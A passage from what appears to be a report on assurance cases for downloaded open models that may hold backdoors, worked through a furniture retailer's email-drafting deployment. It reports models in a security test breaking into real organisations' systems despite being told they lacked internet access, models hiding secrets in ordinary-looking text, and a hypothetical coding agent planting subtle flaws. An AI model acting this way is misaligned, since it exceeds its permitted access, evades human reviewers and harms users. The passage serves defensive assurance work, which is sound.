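All these success rates come from experiments in which the researchers knew the trigger and could test whether it still worked. Someone who decontaminates a downloaded model can measure how much normal performance it lost, but can't tell whether it had a backdoor or whether the backdoor is gone. They can cite the method's record on known backdoors, as with a scanner, but can't report that it removed one from this model.

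### A worked fragment for a downloaded model

An assurance case can avoid much of this difficulty by making a claim about harm in a particular use. Banerjee and Aarne list four defences against tampered models: protecting the systems that developers use, auditing the data, auditing the model, and control. Control means trying to detect and block harmful actions, given that nobody may ever be certain about the model.

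Suppose an online furniture retailer downloads an open model with 8 billion weights and runs it on its own server to draft replies to customers' emails. An employee reads each draft and decides whether to send it. The top-level claim might be: "Even if someone planted behaviour in this model, it cannot pay out money, change an order or show a customer another customer's data, and we can stop using it within an hour." Five smaller claims could support this:

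| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin:** the server runs exactly the files that the publisher released | The publisher's signature on the weights, tokenizer, template and settings, which the server checks at every start | Whether the publisher's own model has a backdoor |
| **Known triggers:** no listed type of trigger noticeably changes the drafts | Dated scanner results, and tests of every single token in front of 200 typical emails, all on the retailer's own hardware | Every type of trigger not on the list |
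| **Limited authority:** the model can read only the current email and that customer's orders, and can only return text | Access rights, firewall settings and tests with a hostile stand-in | Misleading drafts that an employee approves |
| **Rollback:** staff can return to writing replies themselves within an hour | A timed practice run every six months, and stored copies of all drafts | Replies that customers have already received |
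| **Anomalies:** a named employee investigates every odd draft that staff report | A log of how many cases the employee explained and how many remain unexplained | Odd drafts that nobody reports |

The assurance case relies mostly on the claim about authority. To test it, the retailer can temporarily replace the model with a program that tries to open other customers' orders, connect to the internet and issue refunds. This program behaves like a model whose trigger has just appeared, so the retailer doesn't need to find a real trigger. If every attempt fails, a planted behaviour with the same access should fail too, whatever activates it.

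The server has to enforce the limits, because an instruction in the prompt cannot. Matsuoka describes security tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, in which the models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access. A misunderstanding with a partner had left access on, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

According to Matsuoka, a model needs five things to leak data: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a way to send the data out, and someone to receive it. The retailer has little control over some of these. Anyone can send an email containing a trigger, and the reply goes to the sender. Employees would not catch every leak either. In one experiment Matsuoka cites, models hid short secrets in ordinary-looking text, and the receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy.

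The case therefore depends on the model having no access to anyone else's secrets. If it has access only to the sender's own orders, a hidden message can't reveal other people's private information to the sender. That would change if the retailer fine-tuned the model on old customer emails, because models can memorise training text. The assurance case should list "we have not trained the model on customer data" as an assumption, and someone should review the case before any such training.

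Rollback is easy here because the model keeps nothing between emails. An agent with long-term memory would be harder to reset, since an attacker's instructions could remain in the memory after the retailer replaced the model. The stored drafts matter because, at 500 replies a day, a problem that takes two weeks to notice will leave the retailer with 7,000 replies to review. Employees should also not stop investigating an anomaly merely because a new version from the publisher makes it disappear, which is how Fedora's developers lost track of the XZ backdoor.

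The retailer might be tempted to add other claims that its evidence can't support:

| Claim | Why the evidence is insufficient |
|---|---|
| The model contains no planted behaviour | The tests cover only listed triggers and effects that testers can recognise |
| The publisher's safety training would have removed a backdoor | Several backdoors have survived such training |
| We decontaminated the model, so it is clean | Nobody can confirm this without knowing the trigger |
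| Someone among the model's many users would have noticed | Nobody can estimate how likely that is |
| The publisher is honest | The signature shows who published the model, not what they intended |

The retailer may reasonably believe some of these, and can include the publisher's honesty as a stated assumption, but the top-level claim doesn't depend on it. If the publisher were dishonest, customers might receive bad advice about sofas, but the model still couldn't issue a refund.

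The same model would need a different assurance case if the retailer used it to write code for its website. The model might still have no internet access, but its code would run on servers that can reach the internet and every customer's orders. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a popular coding agent whose developer discovers after nine months that it has been inserting subtle flaws into its users' software. Those users could replace the agent quickly, but would have to check or rewrite everything it had produced. The retailer would need evidence about each piece of code before running it, and a reviewer would have to recognise a planted flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake.
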